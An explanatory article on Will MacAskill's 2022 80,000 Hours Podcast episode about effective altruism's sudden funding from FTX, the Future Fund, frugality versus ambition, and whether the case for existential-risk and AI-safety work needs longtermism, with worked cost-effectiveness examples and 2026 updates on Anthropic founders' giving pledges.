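# Will MacAskill on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2022: frugality, ambition and longtermism

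## What was the episode, and what had changed by the time it was recorded?

Episode 130 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast is a conversation of about two and a quarter hours between its host, Rob Wiblin, and Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement and research programme that tries to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money and time, and to act on the findings. They recorded the interview in April 2022, a couple of days before the movement's conference, Effective Altruism Global, opened in London, and it came out on 23 May. They mainly discuss how people used to scrimping now expected to have billions of dollars to give away, a problem few charities ever have. Most of the new money was to come from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX failed in November 2022, and a court later convicted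 its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. McGreevy (2026) reported in *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid* that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and the 25-year sentence in June 2026.

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and advises people on them. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life. Wiblin was its head of research. MacAskill had co-founded it and was still a trustee, so Wiblin was interviewing someone who helped to oversee his employer. Wiblin discloses this in his introduction, according to the transcript that 80,000 Hours published, and later adds that the staff turn to MacAskill when they have a problem they cannot solve. The interview is a friendly conversation between old colleagues, though Wiblin does push back as a fellow member of the movement.

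MacAskill was also an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford, directed the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, and had recently become an advisor to the Future Fund, which gave away FTX money. He had co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, and the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to Clearer Thinking, another interview podcast, these two organisations and 80,000 Hours have together moved over $300 million to effective charities.

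This was MacAskill's third appearance on the show, after two years spent almost entirely on a book, *What We Owe The Future*. He estimates that the book took more than a decade of working time, counting his researchers and advisers, and that almost two years of that went on checking facts. It came out in August 2022 and had its own episode, number 136, so Wiblin keeps cutting short the discussion of it here. MacAskill has since returned to the show, and 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill on how we survive the 'intelligence explosion'* (2026), episode 242, introduces him as a senior research fellow at Forethought.

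### The vocabulary

Both men assume that listeners know a few terms, including "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. MacAskill gave talks recommending it at universities around 2010 and 2011, and Bankman-Fried heard him make the case at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bankman-Fried then worked at Jane Street, a trading firm, and later founded FTX, with the stated aim of giving the proceeds away.

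An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The most common examples are an engineered pandemic and advanced artificial intelligence with aims of its own.

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. In the August episode, which 80,000 Hours also published as a transcript, MacAskill distinguishes this from "strong longtermism", the view that the long-term future is the most important priority of all. He is very confident of the weaker claim and less happy to defend the stronger one in public. He also thinks the difference matters little in practice for now. He guesses that society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding future generations, and he would be delighted with 1%, so he sees no need yet to settle whether the right figure is 10% or more.

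### From the basement to the billions

In 2013 about a dozen people at the Centre for Effective Altruism worked in the basement of an Oxford estate agent's, in a room with almost no daylight. MacAskill remembers an early donor, Fred Mulder, asking whether it was legal, and thinks it probably wasn't. Wiblin remembers a second room, with no windows, that he had to crouch to get into. Starting salaries were £15,000 a year before tax, and lunch was cheap baguettes with plain hummus. The organisation could pay its first staff only because MacAskill had lent it his entire savings of £7,000.

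Expectations were similarly modest. When MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord started out, they were deciding how to divide £1,000, or perhaps £10,000, among existing charities. Ord thought that Giving What We Can might one day have a part-time secretary, but MacAskill told him that a secretary would never be worth the money.

The first big change came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. By about 2020 its potential assets were $14 billion. The second came from FTX. In the episode MacAskill cites a *Forbes* estimate of $24 billion for Bankman-Fried's net worth and a figure of about $6 billion for Gary Wang, who helped create the exchange. Bankman-Fried intended to give away about 99% of his fortune, and MacAskill understood that the other early employees planned to do the same.

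These figures were estimates of personal wealth that its owners had promised to give away, and charities had not yet received it. Much of it was in crypto assets and unsold shares of a private company. In July 2021, 80,000 Hours published a rough estimate that about $46 billion was "committed" to effective altruism, of which some $39 billion belonged to two sources, Moskovitz and Tuna, and FTX. Actual donations were far less, at about $420 million a year, or around 1% of the total, and the FTX founders were so far giving only millions.

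The same estimate came with a warning that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash or to a competitor, and that selling a large part of such stakes might sink the price. MacAskill himself wrote that spring that crypto assets were volatile and hard to value, and that the total could fall a long way if FTX crashed. In the conversation with Wiblin, he attributes the $24 billion to *Forbes* but leaves out the warning, and at one point he speaks of "the amount they've raised", as though the money were already in hand.

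Even on a cautious view of the fortunes, money had grown faster than the number of people able to spend it well. The July 2021 estimate calls this a funding overhang and illustrates it with figures that its author describes as semi-made-up:

- In 2015 the movement has $10 billion and 2,500 people. Employing 30% of them at $100,000 each costs $75 million a year. The capital can yield $200 million a year indefinitely, which leaves $125 million over.
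- In 2021 it has $50 billion and 7,500 people. The wage bill rises to $225 million and the yield to $1 billion, which leaves $775 million over.

So the number of people triples while the surplus grows sixfold. On these assumptions, the shortage is now of people who can think of good ways to use the money, run large projects and judge grants, rather than of cash. But the calculation depends on a weak first line, which treats the whole fortune, including a stake in a young crypto exchange, as an endowment that yields 2% a year.

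The shortage also varied by cause. MacAskill tells Wiblin that global health programmes such as bed nets and cash transfers still had huge gaps to fill. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was aiming to direct a billion dollars a year. Very few organisations worked explicitly on the long-term future, so a donor who cared most about that had to help create new ones.

### The Future Fund

That was the job of the Future Fund. In its launch notice of 28 February 2022, FTX Future Fund (2022) promised to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle manage $1 billion. The larger figure was more than twice what the whole movement had recently been giving in a year. Bankman-Fried was the main donor, with large contributions from Wang and two other FTX figures, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. The fund's areas of interest included the safe development of AI, catastrophic biological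 risks, better institutions, economic growth and relations between the great powers. It especially wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year usefully.

The fund's stated goal for 2022 was to test ways of giving money away at scale, and it began with two. One was an open call, in which anyone could apply until 21 March. By MacAskill's count, it drew 1,800 applications. The fund had promised everyone a reply within 14 days and met that deadline for about nine in ten applicants, although some replies were not decisions. About 90% of the applications were easy to refuse. Bankman-Fried had tweeted the call, which brought in a lot of crypto pitches, and many ordinary nonprofits had applied from unrelated fields. The fund eventually backed 69 applications, about 4%, with $27 million.

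The other was regranting, in which outsiders hand out a donor's money on their own judgement. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes a first group of 21 part-time grantmakers with budgets typically ranging from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. One reason was that a large funder does not always hear of the best opportunities. MacAskill gives Wiblin another, that he did not want so much power over funding to sit in one place. By the middle of 2022, the fund's own staff had still chosen where most of the money went. Of roughly $132 million in grants and investments, they had directed $73 million to 25 projects, while regrantors had directed $31 million.

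A handful of people had to get through 1,800 proposals. Bankman-Fried's advice, which Wiblin relays from an earlier interview, was to read a proposal for one minute, ask whether another week of study would be likely to change the decision, and decide straight away if not. MacAskill puts more weight on strategy, which in biology, for instance, rules out a large part of the field before anyone studies a budget. His first rule of thumb there was to be wary of medical responses to pathogens, because the research is often as useful to an attacker as to a defender and because the very worst pathogens would tend to get around drugs and vaccines. Physical defences, such as very good masks or far-ultraviolet light that sterilises a room, ought to work against nearly anything.

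MacAskill thought that reducing the risk of war between great powers was enormously important and still neglected, but there is no reliable way to tell whether a grant in that area has helped. He had not decided whether to fund such work anyway, "shooting in the dark a little bit", or to conclude that it did not meet the bar for funding.

MacAskill was helping to spend the new money he described in the interview, and his role was larger than his title of "advisor" suggests. The launch notice lists him as one of a team of four, with Nick Beckstead (the chief executive), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. He had helped to choose the early hires, define the fund's scope, pick its name and draw up the list of projects it hoped to see. He had also spent much of the two weeks before his conversation with Wiblin on applications.

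### A guide to the conversation

Wiblin announces "the main topic for today" only after an hour. The discussion of money then runs for almost exactly another hour. The times below follow the transcript's chapter marks, with some short chapters merged.

| Starts at | Lasts about | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0:03 | 7 min | Writing *What We Owe The Future*, and why so much nonfiction contains errors |
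| 0:09 | 16 min | A preview of the book: whether history had to arrive at today's moral values, with the abolition of slavery as the main case |
| 0:26 | 8 min | Whether to argue from longtermism or simply from the size of existential risk |
| 0:33 | 20 min | MacAskill's workload, his past depression and his life outside work |
| 0:53 | 7 min | People and projects he admires, among them a tiny charity that fights lead paint in Malawi |
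| 1:00 | 14 min | The case for ambition, and projects that can absorb a lot of money |
| 1:14 | 15 min | What could go wrong with so much funding |
| 1:29 | 9 min | What holds people back from ambitious plans |
| 1:38 | 15 min | The Future Fund |
| 1:53 | 4 min | Whether to give now or invest and give later |
| 1:57 | 3 min | Where he disagrees with Bankman-Fried and Beckstead |
| 2:00 | 3 min | Futures that contain vast suffering |
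| 2:03 | 6 min | His plans for the years ahead |
| 2:09 | 6 min | The history of the potato |

The hour on money was also a rehearsal for MacAskill's opening talk at the London conference, which expected 1,300 people and had "A Culture of Ambition" as its unofficial theme. He also wrote a long post on the funding situation that spring. DavidNash (2022), in *Monthly Overload of EA*, a digest of the movement's news, put that post at the top of its links on 27 May, just above Theo Hawking's critical piece "Bad Omens in Current Community Building". In the post, MacAskill also set out the phrase "judicious ambition", his name for aiming at very large results while guarding against the harms that money and scale can bring. The podcast's description of the episode uses the phrase, but he never says it to Wiblin.

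## Should altruists with plenty of money spend boldly or stay frugal?

MacAskill thinks altruists should spend boldly on their work and stay fairly frugal in private. He defends bold spending on grounds of expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) and frugality on grounds of trust.

### The case for aiming high

The argument for ambition in the 80,000 Hours transcript starts from the claim that the amount of good that people do has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme cases make up much of the total. This makes the mean higher than the median. Suppose that 99 projects each do 1 unit of good and the hundredth does 1,000. The median is 1 unit and the mean is about 11, so someone who aims to do a typical amount of good is aiming for only 1 unit.

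MacAskill's clearest evidence comes from earning to give, because donations are easy to count. Bankman-Fried gave FTX a 20% chance of success when he founded it. MacAskill says that even a fifth of the resulting fortune is more than Bankman-Fried could have made by staying at Jane Street. On the *Forbes* estimate of $24 billion, a fifth is $4.8 billion. MacAskill expects the same pattern in politics, where very few people become head of government, and in research, where a handful of people found whole fields.

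This evidence is weaker than it sounds. FTX comes up in the conversation because it seemed to have succeeded, and neither man counts the people who left good jobs to start an exchange and made nothing. A fat-tailed distribution means that most of the value comes from the biggest successes, but it doesn't show that people who aim for them achieve them.

MacAskill argues that people who spend their money on themselves benefit much more from a rise in income from $100,000 to $200,000 than from a rise from $1 million to $1.1 million. If they give the extra money away, it does roughly the same amount of good in either case. So an altruist choosing between a sure $1 million and a one-in-five chance of $10 million should take the gamble, while a selfish person might sensibly refuse it. MacAskill acknowledges that most people who follow this advice will fail.

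The advice suits small donors best. Someone whose fortune makes up a large share of all the money for a cause will use up the best opportunities and have to fund worse ones. A donor with $24 billion should therefore worry more about losing it than the simple argument implies. In his May 2022 post on funding, MacAskill gives these diminishing returns as a reason to spread donations over time, and discusses what would happen if GiveWell lowered its bar from eight times to five times the value of giving cash to poor households.

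People also have to live with the likelihood of failure. MacAskill suggests choosing work that would feel worthwhile even if it achieved nothing, as curiosity-driven scientists do. He suspects that researchers who insist on having an impact settle for safe, minor applications, when a 1-in-100 chance of a fundamental contribution would be worth more. Wiblin proposes grants to help people leave a path that has not worked out, and MacAskill has wondered about a prize for honourable failures. They also like the idea of a public "hall of fame" for good decisions that turned out badly, though MacAskill admits that it is often hard to tell a good bet that lost from a bad one.

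### When does a bigger project beat a better one?

MacAskill and Ord, with £1,000 to donate, needed only to compare benefit divided by cost. Wiblin says that donors with billions available and few projects to fund should instead compare benefit minus cost. MacAskill gives the example of an organisation that is half as cost-effective as another but can use ten times the money. He says it does five times as much good, which he qualifies with "not quite", as the other organisation.

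That correction matters more than either man suggests. Money spent on the larger project can't be spent elsewhere, so we should subtract from the good each dollar does its last-dollar value, which is the good a dollar does in the least effective grant a funder still makes. Some invented figures, which are not MacAskill's, show how much this subtraction matters. Project A costs $1 million and does 10 units of good per dollar, while Project B costs $10 million and does 5 units per dollar.

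| Last-dollar value (units per dollar) | Net good from A (millions) | Net good from B (millions) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | B |
| 2 | 8 | 30 | B |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | B |
| 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 | A |
| 6 | 4 | −10 | A |

Choosing B over A means spending an extra $9 million for an extra 40 million units, or about 4.4 units per dollar. If the money could do more than that elsewhere, A is better. MacAskill's "five times as much good" corresponds to the top row, which assumes the money would do no good elsewhere.

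A funder with enough money and a last-dollar value below 5 should fund both A and B, unless the two compete for something other than money, such as the same founder. So the advice to think big is for talented people deciding what to start, and how good it is depends on how accurately they estimate how much money there will be.

One reader of the May post objected that the movement should never stop caring about cost-effectiveness, and should simply calculate it for a budget of $10 million instead of $10,000. That seems right, and it is consistent with MacAskill's advice, because subtracting costs from benefits is still a way to judge cost-effectiveness, one that values money realistically.

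MacAskill had called such projects "megaprojects", but the word already referred to dams and other infrastructure known for going over budget. He now prefers "massively scalable projects", since the idea is to start small and build something that could become very large. The example he gives Wiblin is film and television. He was advising a venture led by Natalie Cargill, with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and he thinks the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped to set up a programme for detecting asteroids. That's plausible, but he doesn't estimate what a typical documentary achieves.

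The post also uses a numerical example to argue for trying many things. A funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, and 99 achieve nothing. The other reveals a way to spend $100 million that does 20% more good per dollar than the last dollar the funder would otherwise give. That extra good is worth $20 million of ordinary giving, and the grants cost $10 million, so the funder comes out $10 million ahead.

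But if the discovery is only 10% better than ordinary giving, the gain just covers the cost of the search, and at 5% better the funder loses $5 million. Few grantmakers could measure a difference that small, especially in work on the long-term future, where results may take decades to show.

### What money can spoil

MacAskill tells Wiblin that he sees several dangers. Apparent extravagance could put off the morally serious people the movement most wants. Newcomers might join for the money. Members might drift towards donors' beliefs because it is convenient. Weak projects might never close, since a charity, unlike a company, doesn't go out of business when it lacks customers. Wiblin thinks the money wasted on such a project is a smaller loss than the work of its staff, who could be doing something better.

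MacAskill cites the Future Fund's regrantors as a safeguard against convenient beliefs, because they could back ideas that the fund's staff doubted. This safeguard is limited, since the fund picked the regrantors itself. The fund was also considering prizes for anyone who shifted its views on an important question, such as the size of the risk from AI, by a set amount.

MacAskill had also offered on the movement's online forum to pay for criticism of its core beliefs, but surprisingly few people accepted. He and Wiblin think critics underestimate how welcome they are. The two men may be right, but it is hard for them to know, because people who fear losing their grants are unlikely to tell a grantmaker.

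MacAskill wants the movement to celebrate charities that shut themselves down when their projects prove weak. No Lean Season helped poor rural workers move to cities for seasonal jobs. It had been through Y Combinator, a well-known programme for start-ups, and looked very promising. Then a randomised trial found that it worked less well than its staff had hoped, and they closed it. "When does this happen?" MacAskill asks, delighted. In the post, he gives a second reason for the closure that he doesn't mention in the interview, that the charity had to end its relationship with a partner organisation. He would like to see many more charities close when their results disappoint. He thinks that if ten people each start a nonprofit and one does brilliantly, the other nine should probably close theirs and join that one.

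MacAskill's answer to extravagance and insincerity is the costly signal, a term from evolutionary biology for an act that shows sincerity because it is harder for the insincere to perform. Giving away a large share of one's income hurts less if one cares about the people it helps, so the gift is evidence of how much the giver cares. Taking a convenient flight is no such evidence, because a devoted worker and a freeloader would accept it equally easily. This is why MacAskill takes his own donations more seriously now that they hardly affect the total. He guesses that he loses about two days' worth of working time by donating, and he thinks this is worthwhile for someone in his position.

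Wiblin objects that skimping can itself be unserious. When people take badly timed flights to save money and lose a night's sleep before important work, it suggests to him that they don't think the work matters much. MacAskill largely agrees. When he was younger, he spent 18 hours in Doha airport to save £45, or £2.50 an hour, and he wouldn't advise it now. He charges work costs to work and makes his sacrifices out of his own pay. This settles most of the disagreement, although an outsider who sees someone staying in a good hotel can't tell which budget paid for it.

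The signal also weakens as the rewards grow. It works only while an insincere person would lose more by faking it than they would gain by being trusted. Donating a tenth of a salary will deter someone who wants free dinners, but not someone who hopes for a grant of several million dollars. In the post, MacAskill praises Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Toyota Corolla. Those are small sacrifices for a billionaire, who can gain a great deal from a reputation for selflessness.

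### The forum argument of spring 2022

The post distinguishes errors of commission, where the money does harm, such as by damaging the movement's culture or paying for bad projects, from errors of omission, where good things go undone because people thought too small. MacAskill's "judicious ambition" means guarding against both, but he thinks errors of omission are more likely. They are easier to overlook because people criticise projects that go wrong but don't notice the ones nobody started. He points to the Gates Foundation, which gives away about $6 billion a year, more than any other foundation, while the fortune behind it keeps growing.

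He backs this up with a calculation about recruitment. If a $200 retreat has more than a 1-in-500,000 chance of inspiring someone to donate $100 million over a lifetime, it pays for itself. But the same arithmetic would justify a $2,000 retreat at odds of 1 in 50,000, and nobody can tell those odds apart, so the calculation sets no clear limit on spending. MacAskill does say that a cheaper option is better if it works equally well, and that lavish spending can send the wrong message.

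George Rosenfeld had already worried on the forum about how the new spending looked. He thought most of it was probably justified, but he kept having to defend transatlantic flights to conferences, weekly restaurant dinners for student groups and weekends in rented houses. Some of those who objected were committed members.

Rosenfeld also worried that money could distort people's judgement. A first-year student who reads a free copy of MacAskill's first book soon discovers that organising a longtermist group brings pay, travel and a generous budget, and may then be less inclined to look for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld had met organisers who were drawn by the money even though longtermism hadn't convinced them. One of his suggestions was that members keep in mind that every $5,000 or so spent on a speculative project could have saved a life.

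Several readers were put off by frugality instead. One had taken the early reluctance to spend as a sign that members were acting out altruism instead of working out what an altruist should do. Another, who hired staff, heard candidates ask why such important work paid so little more often than why it paid so much. Others pointed out that low pay had kept out people with families or without savings. These replies answer the complaint about appearances fairly well, since spending repels some good people and attracts others, but they don't address the student's incentives.

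Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, gave the most serious warning in a long comment under MacAskill's post, where he said he feared a culture that rewards deception. He argued that once a movement visibly has money, its members can no longer assume that a newcomer shares their aims, and that within five years someone might work full-time on getting a particular grantmaker to say yes. He expected donors to notice and pull back, leaving much less of the pledged money than people were counting on. He had also caught himself asking which plans could absorb the funds instead of which were most likely to succeed. This is a real drawback of thinking in terms of scale that a calculation of benefit minus cost leaves out.

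Ben Kuhn modelled a similar fear. He wrote that if grifters only took half the money, the movement would lose half its impact, which is tolerable when the best projects are many times better than the rest. But grifters also seek power, help each other get it and hide information that might expose them, while honest people grow disgusted and leave. He thought that without countermeasures, the share of grift would tend towards 100%.

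Kuhn based the model on how large companies decay, and he had only a few anecdotes as evidence that the same thing was happening in effective altruism. One reader could imagine grift reaching a quarter of spending but not all of it. Another replied that funders turned down most applicants and expected results before they paid again. That check works for malaria nets, but when nobody can measure success for decades, a funder has to judge character and plans, and a skilled deceiver can fake both. Kuhn and Habryka seem to me closer to the real weakness than Rosenfeld, because choosing hotels more carefully would not protect funders from this kind of deception.

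### A fat tail of losses

In the case for ambition, failure mostly means having no effect. The 99 unsuccessful grants in the example of 100 do nothing. But suppose one of them does enough harm to cancel out the good done by $20 million of ordinary giving, perhaps by funding published research that helps someone build a weapon. The funder's $10 million gain becomes a $10 million loss. If harms are fat-tailed too, rare disasters can determine whether the grants do more good than harm overall.

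MacAskill acknowledges in the post that a failed company can at worst go bankrupt, whereas the harm from a project meant to do good is "basically unbounded". He tells Wiblin that ambitious people should avoid spoiling a field for others or spreading dangerous information. He also says his biggest disagreement with Bankman-Fried is probably over caution, with Bankman-Fried closer to the "gung-ho" end.

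When several people could each launch a risky project, the most optimistic of them will tend to go ahead, even if the others are right to hold back. MacAskill's safeguard is to consult the others and follow the majority view. He adds that the opposite mistake, letting one pessimist veto anything, is also common, and that effective altruists are on the whole too cautious.

Consulting others should catch honest mistakes. But most of the harmful projects MacAskill had heard of came from people who wanted power or did not care what others thought, and such people will not wait for a majority to agree. A few years without a disaster is also weak evidence that the risk is low. MacAskill argues that a short run of results from a fat-tailed distribution will probably understate the average, because the biggest successes are rare, and the same reasoning applies to rare disasters.

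The expected-value argument supports bold attempts whose worst outcome is wasted money and time. It gives much less support to ventures that could ruin people who never agreed to the risk, and the size of the possible success is not enough to justify them.

### The fortunes of 2026

New money has reopened the question. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued at $112 billion. In July 2021, the total "committed" to effective altruism was about $46 billion. Many of the company's founders and staff have close ties to the movement, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

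Charities have not yet received most of this money. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Anthropic told investors the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. The founders have left the timing and the recipients open. Sataua valued the same pledges at about $79 billion in late October, so the estimate rose by some $33 billion in under a month. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Gamboa (2026) reported in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* that the company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, which shareholders had yet to approve. Critics told Gamboa's news agency that AI companies use such pledges to win goodwill.

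If even a fifth of the founders' money reaches the causes effective altruists favour, the last-dollar value there should fall, and projects like B become more attractive. If it goes elsewhere, A remains the better choice. Nobody knows yet which will happen, so it makes sense to prepare in ways that cost little if the money never comes. Pollard gives the example of GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone and has raised investment for a supply chain that could deliver many more handsets, at about $15 each. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has gone further and raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expects much more funding for such work.

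The danger of convenient beliefs is greater when a group that studies the risks of AI depends on gifts from Anthropic's staff. Such a group has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, whatever the donors intend.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to lean too heavily on one funder. There are more donors this time, including some of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. But the founders' pledge, the staff's shares and the planned public fund all depend on Anthropic's stock price. Part of the older money does too, since Moskovitz invested early in the company and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025.

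## Does the case for existential-risk and AI-safety work need longtermism?

Most of the case for existential-risk and AI-safety work doesn't need longtermism. Someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to want far more work on AI safety and pandemics if the risks are anywhere near as high as MacAskill and Wiblin believe. Longtermism starts to matter when people have to choose between this work and other good causes, or between different ways of doing it.

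Wiblin raises the issue because listeners kept asking about it. Like many of them, he thinks there is at least a 10% chance that, within our lifetimes, things go so badly that we could die and lose everything we care about. Anyone who believes that has reason enough to act, even if they don't care about future generations, so he asks why not drop the difficult philosophy and just tell people they are in danger.

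The blogger Scott Alexander had raised the same question that month in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He concludes that AI might kill anyone under about 50 and everyone they know, though Cotra's figures are for when such AI arrives, not how likely it is to kill anyone. Alexander sees no reason to start instead by asking people whether a descendant in the year 30,000 matters as much as they do.

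Alexander also thinks that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree in practice. To produce a disagreement, he had to invent a choice between certainly lifting a billion people out of poverty and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for people alive today, but a longtermist would strongly prefer the chance to prevent the war. He doubts that anyone faces choices like this.

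Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, had made a similar case on his blog on 11 February. In *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk*, he argues that it is enough to believe that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in one's lifetime and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. His own guess for AI is 10–20%. Nanda gives more weight to people alive now than to distant generations and doesn't really consider himself a longtermist, but he says this makes basically no difference to what he does.

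### What should the public hear?

MacAskill says the question keeps him up at night. He doesn't reject the direct case, which he notes Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* already makes, and he sees benefits in trying both approaches.

He also thinks it takes evidence to know which message persuades people. He tells Wiblin that in unpublished tests, pandemics did very well and AI did quite poorly. That was awkward for supporters of the direct case, because most of them thought AI was by far the biggest danger.

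But the evidence about AI was thinner than it sounds in the interview. Around the time his book came out, MacAskill explained in a comment under Alexander's post that the research group Rethink Priorities had run the tests and had not tried a message about AI. It had asked people how much the government should prepare for about ten risks, and AI came last. MacAskill wrote that this didn't tell us very much. He also thought that people had responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. A reader replied that two of the three most successful messages were mainly about risk.

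Longtermism was the least popular idea in two later studies. Rethink Priorities published one of them, a study of about 2,100 American adults, in November 2024. Longtermism came last whether participants saw its name, a description or both. In the other study, about 1,200 British adults rated AI safety, pandemic preparedness and the reduction of global catastrophic risks highest. The researchers estimated that about 70% of people would choose even the second-least popular idea, "effective giving", over longtermism.

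These were pilot studies of names and short descriptions, and people who like a phrase may not change career because of it. The American description of longtermism also mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", whereas MacAskill prefers to start with people's grandchildren. Still, AI safety was clearly no harder to sell than longtermism. The British adults most wanted to learn more about reducing global catastrophic risks, with AI safety close behind. MacAskill's doubts about the public appeal of AI risk were reasonable in 2022, but they are no longer a good reason to lead with longtermism.

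MacAskill says he is moved most by the idea that people should hear what you believe and why. Suppose you want people to become vegetarian for the sake of animals, but you talk about the health benefits because they seem more persuasive. People might give up beef and eat more chicken, which could mean that more animals suffer. He doesn't think this actually happens, but the example shows the danger of persuading people without giving them your own reason. In his comment, he adds that if AI progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined only because of that danger might not move on to the next most important problem for the long term.

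This is a good reason for MacAskill to talk about longtermism, since that is why he does the work, and an equally good reason for Nanda to talk about the danger to people alive now. It doesn't settle what a movement that includes both of them should tell newcomers. Nanda admits that his pitch could produce a movement that misses the next big problem, just as one built only around global poverty might never have taken up longtermism.

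### How far does the case from present lives go?

MacAskill also thinks the answer depends on how high the risk is. Some people put the chance of human extinction from AI within 20 years at 90% or more, and he thinks it's plausible that they should just talk about that risk. If the risk is much lower, it is harder to choose between work on AI, pandemics, people's values and dangers nobody has thought of yet, so the underlying moral view matters more.

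He adds that a high risk of extinction makes the problem very important on any reasonable moral view, but effective altruists are trying to find the most important problem, which is "a much higher bar".

The figures in this rough calculation are illustrative and aren't MacAskill's. About 8 billion people are alive today, so cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million of them in expectation. If bed nets save a life for about $5,000, saving 8 million people that way would cost $40 billion. A project that achieves the same cut in risk for less than $40 billion is therefore more cost-effective than bed nets, even if only people alive today count.

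| Cut in extinction risk (percentage points) | Present lives saved, in expectation | Cost of saving as many with nets | Cost per life if the cut costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 million | $400 billion | $125 |
| 0.1 | 8 million | $40 billion | $1,250 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | $4 billion | $12,500 |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | $400 million | $125,000 |

Now suppose that $10 billion of work removes a hundredth of whatever risk there is. If the risk is 10%, the work cuts it by 0.1 percentage points and saves a life for every $1,250 spent, a quarter of what it costs with nets. If the risk is 1%, which is Nanda's threshold, saving a life costs $12,500 and nets are the better choice. So whether a 1% risk is enough depends on how much the work reduces it.

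A reader of Nanda's post made much the same objection. Many people in the field doubt that most alignment research reduces the danger, and some think careless work increases it. Someone who campaigns against factory farming can also reply that their own problem is important and neglected. Alexander is more optimistic. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through ordinary giving, and he thinks $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction in risk. But nobody can measure such small changes in risk, and in the table, nets become the better choice if the reduction is ten times smaller.

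Longtermism makes the result much less sensitive to these guesses. If humanity's survival leads to even a thousand times as many future lives as there are people today, the $125,000 per life in the bottom row falls to about $125. Another reader of Alexander's post valued longtermism because it keeps AI near the top of the list even if the risk over 30 years is only one in a thousand.

MacAskill is wary of this kind of argument in public. He thinks that talk of tiny probabilities and enormous amounts of value has given people the impression that longtermists believe the risk is tiny. He says even someone on the sceptical end should think the risk is about as high as that of dying in a car crash.

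### What should governments pay?

Governments don't have to find the best possible use of a dollar. They routinely pay far more than $5,000 to save a citizen's life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this to argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They reason as follows:

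1. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for a century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together they give a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. An American's chance of dying this way in the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
2. A programme of better protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It would cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
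3. That saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and they discount it by 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans alive today.

They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a 3% discount rate and the department's main value of $11.8 million a life, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

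Most of the assumptions in the list are cautious, but the 0.1-point cut is mostly guesswork. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine all the ways the decade might go and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That's plausible, but on their cautious figures, the programme costs more than it is worth if the true cut is less than about 0.06 points.

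The same programme looks much less cost-effective than bed nets. Cutting the risk of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. Even a 0.5-point cut costs $16,000 a life. So the programme can be an excellent use of tax money and still do less for people alive today than spending the same amount on nets. A donor could choose to fund only the best parts of it. Shulman and Thornley budget up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and that spending would match nets if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.025 points.

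Other economic work supports their claim about governments. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no value. He roughly estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person.

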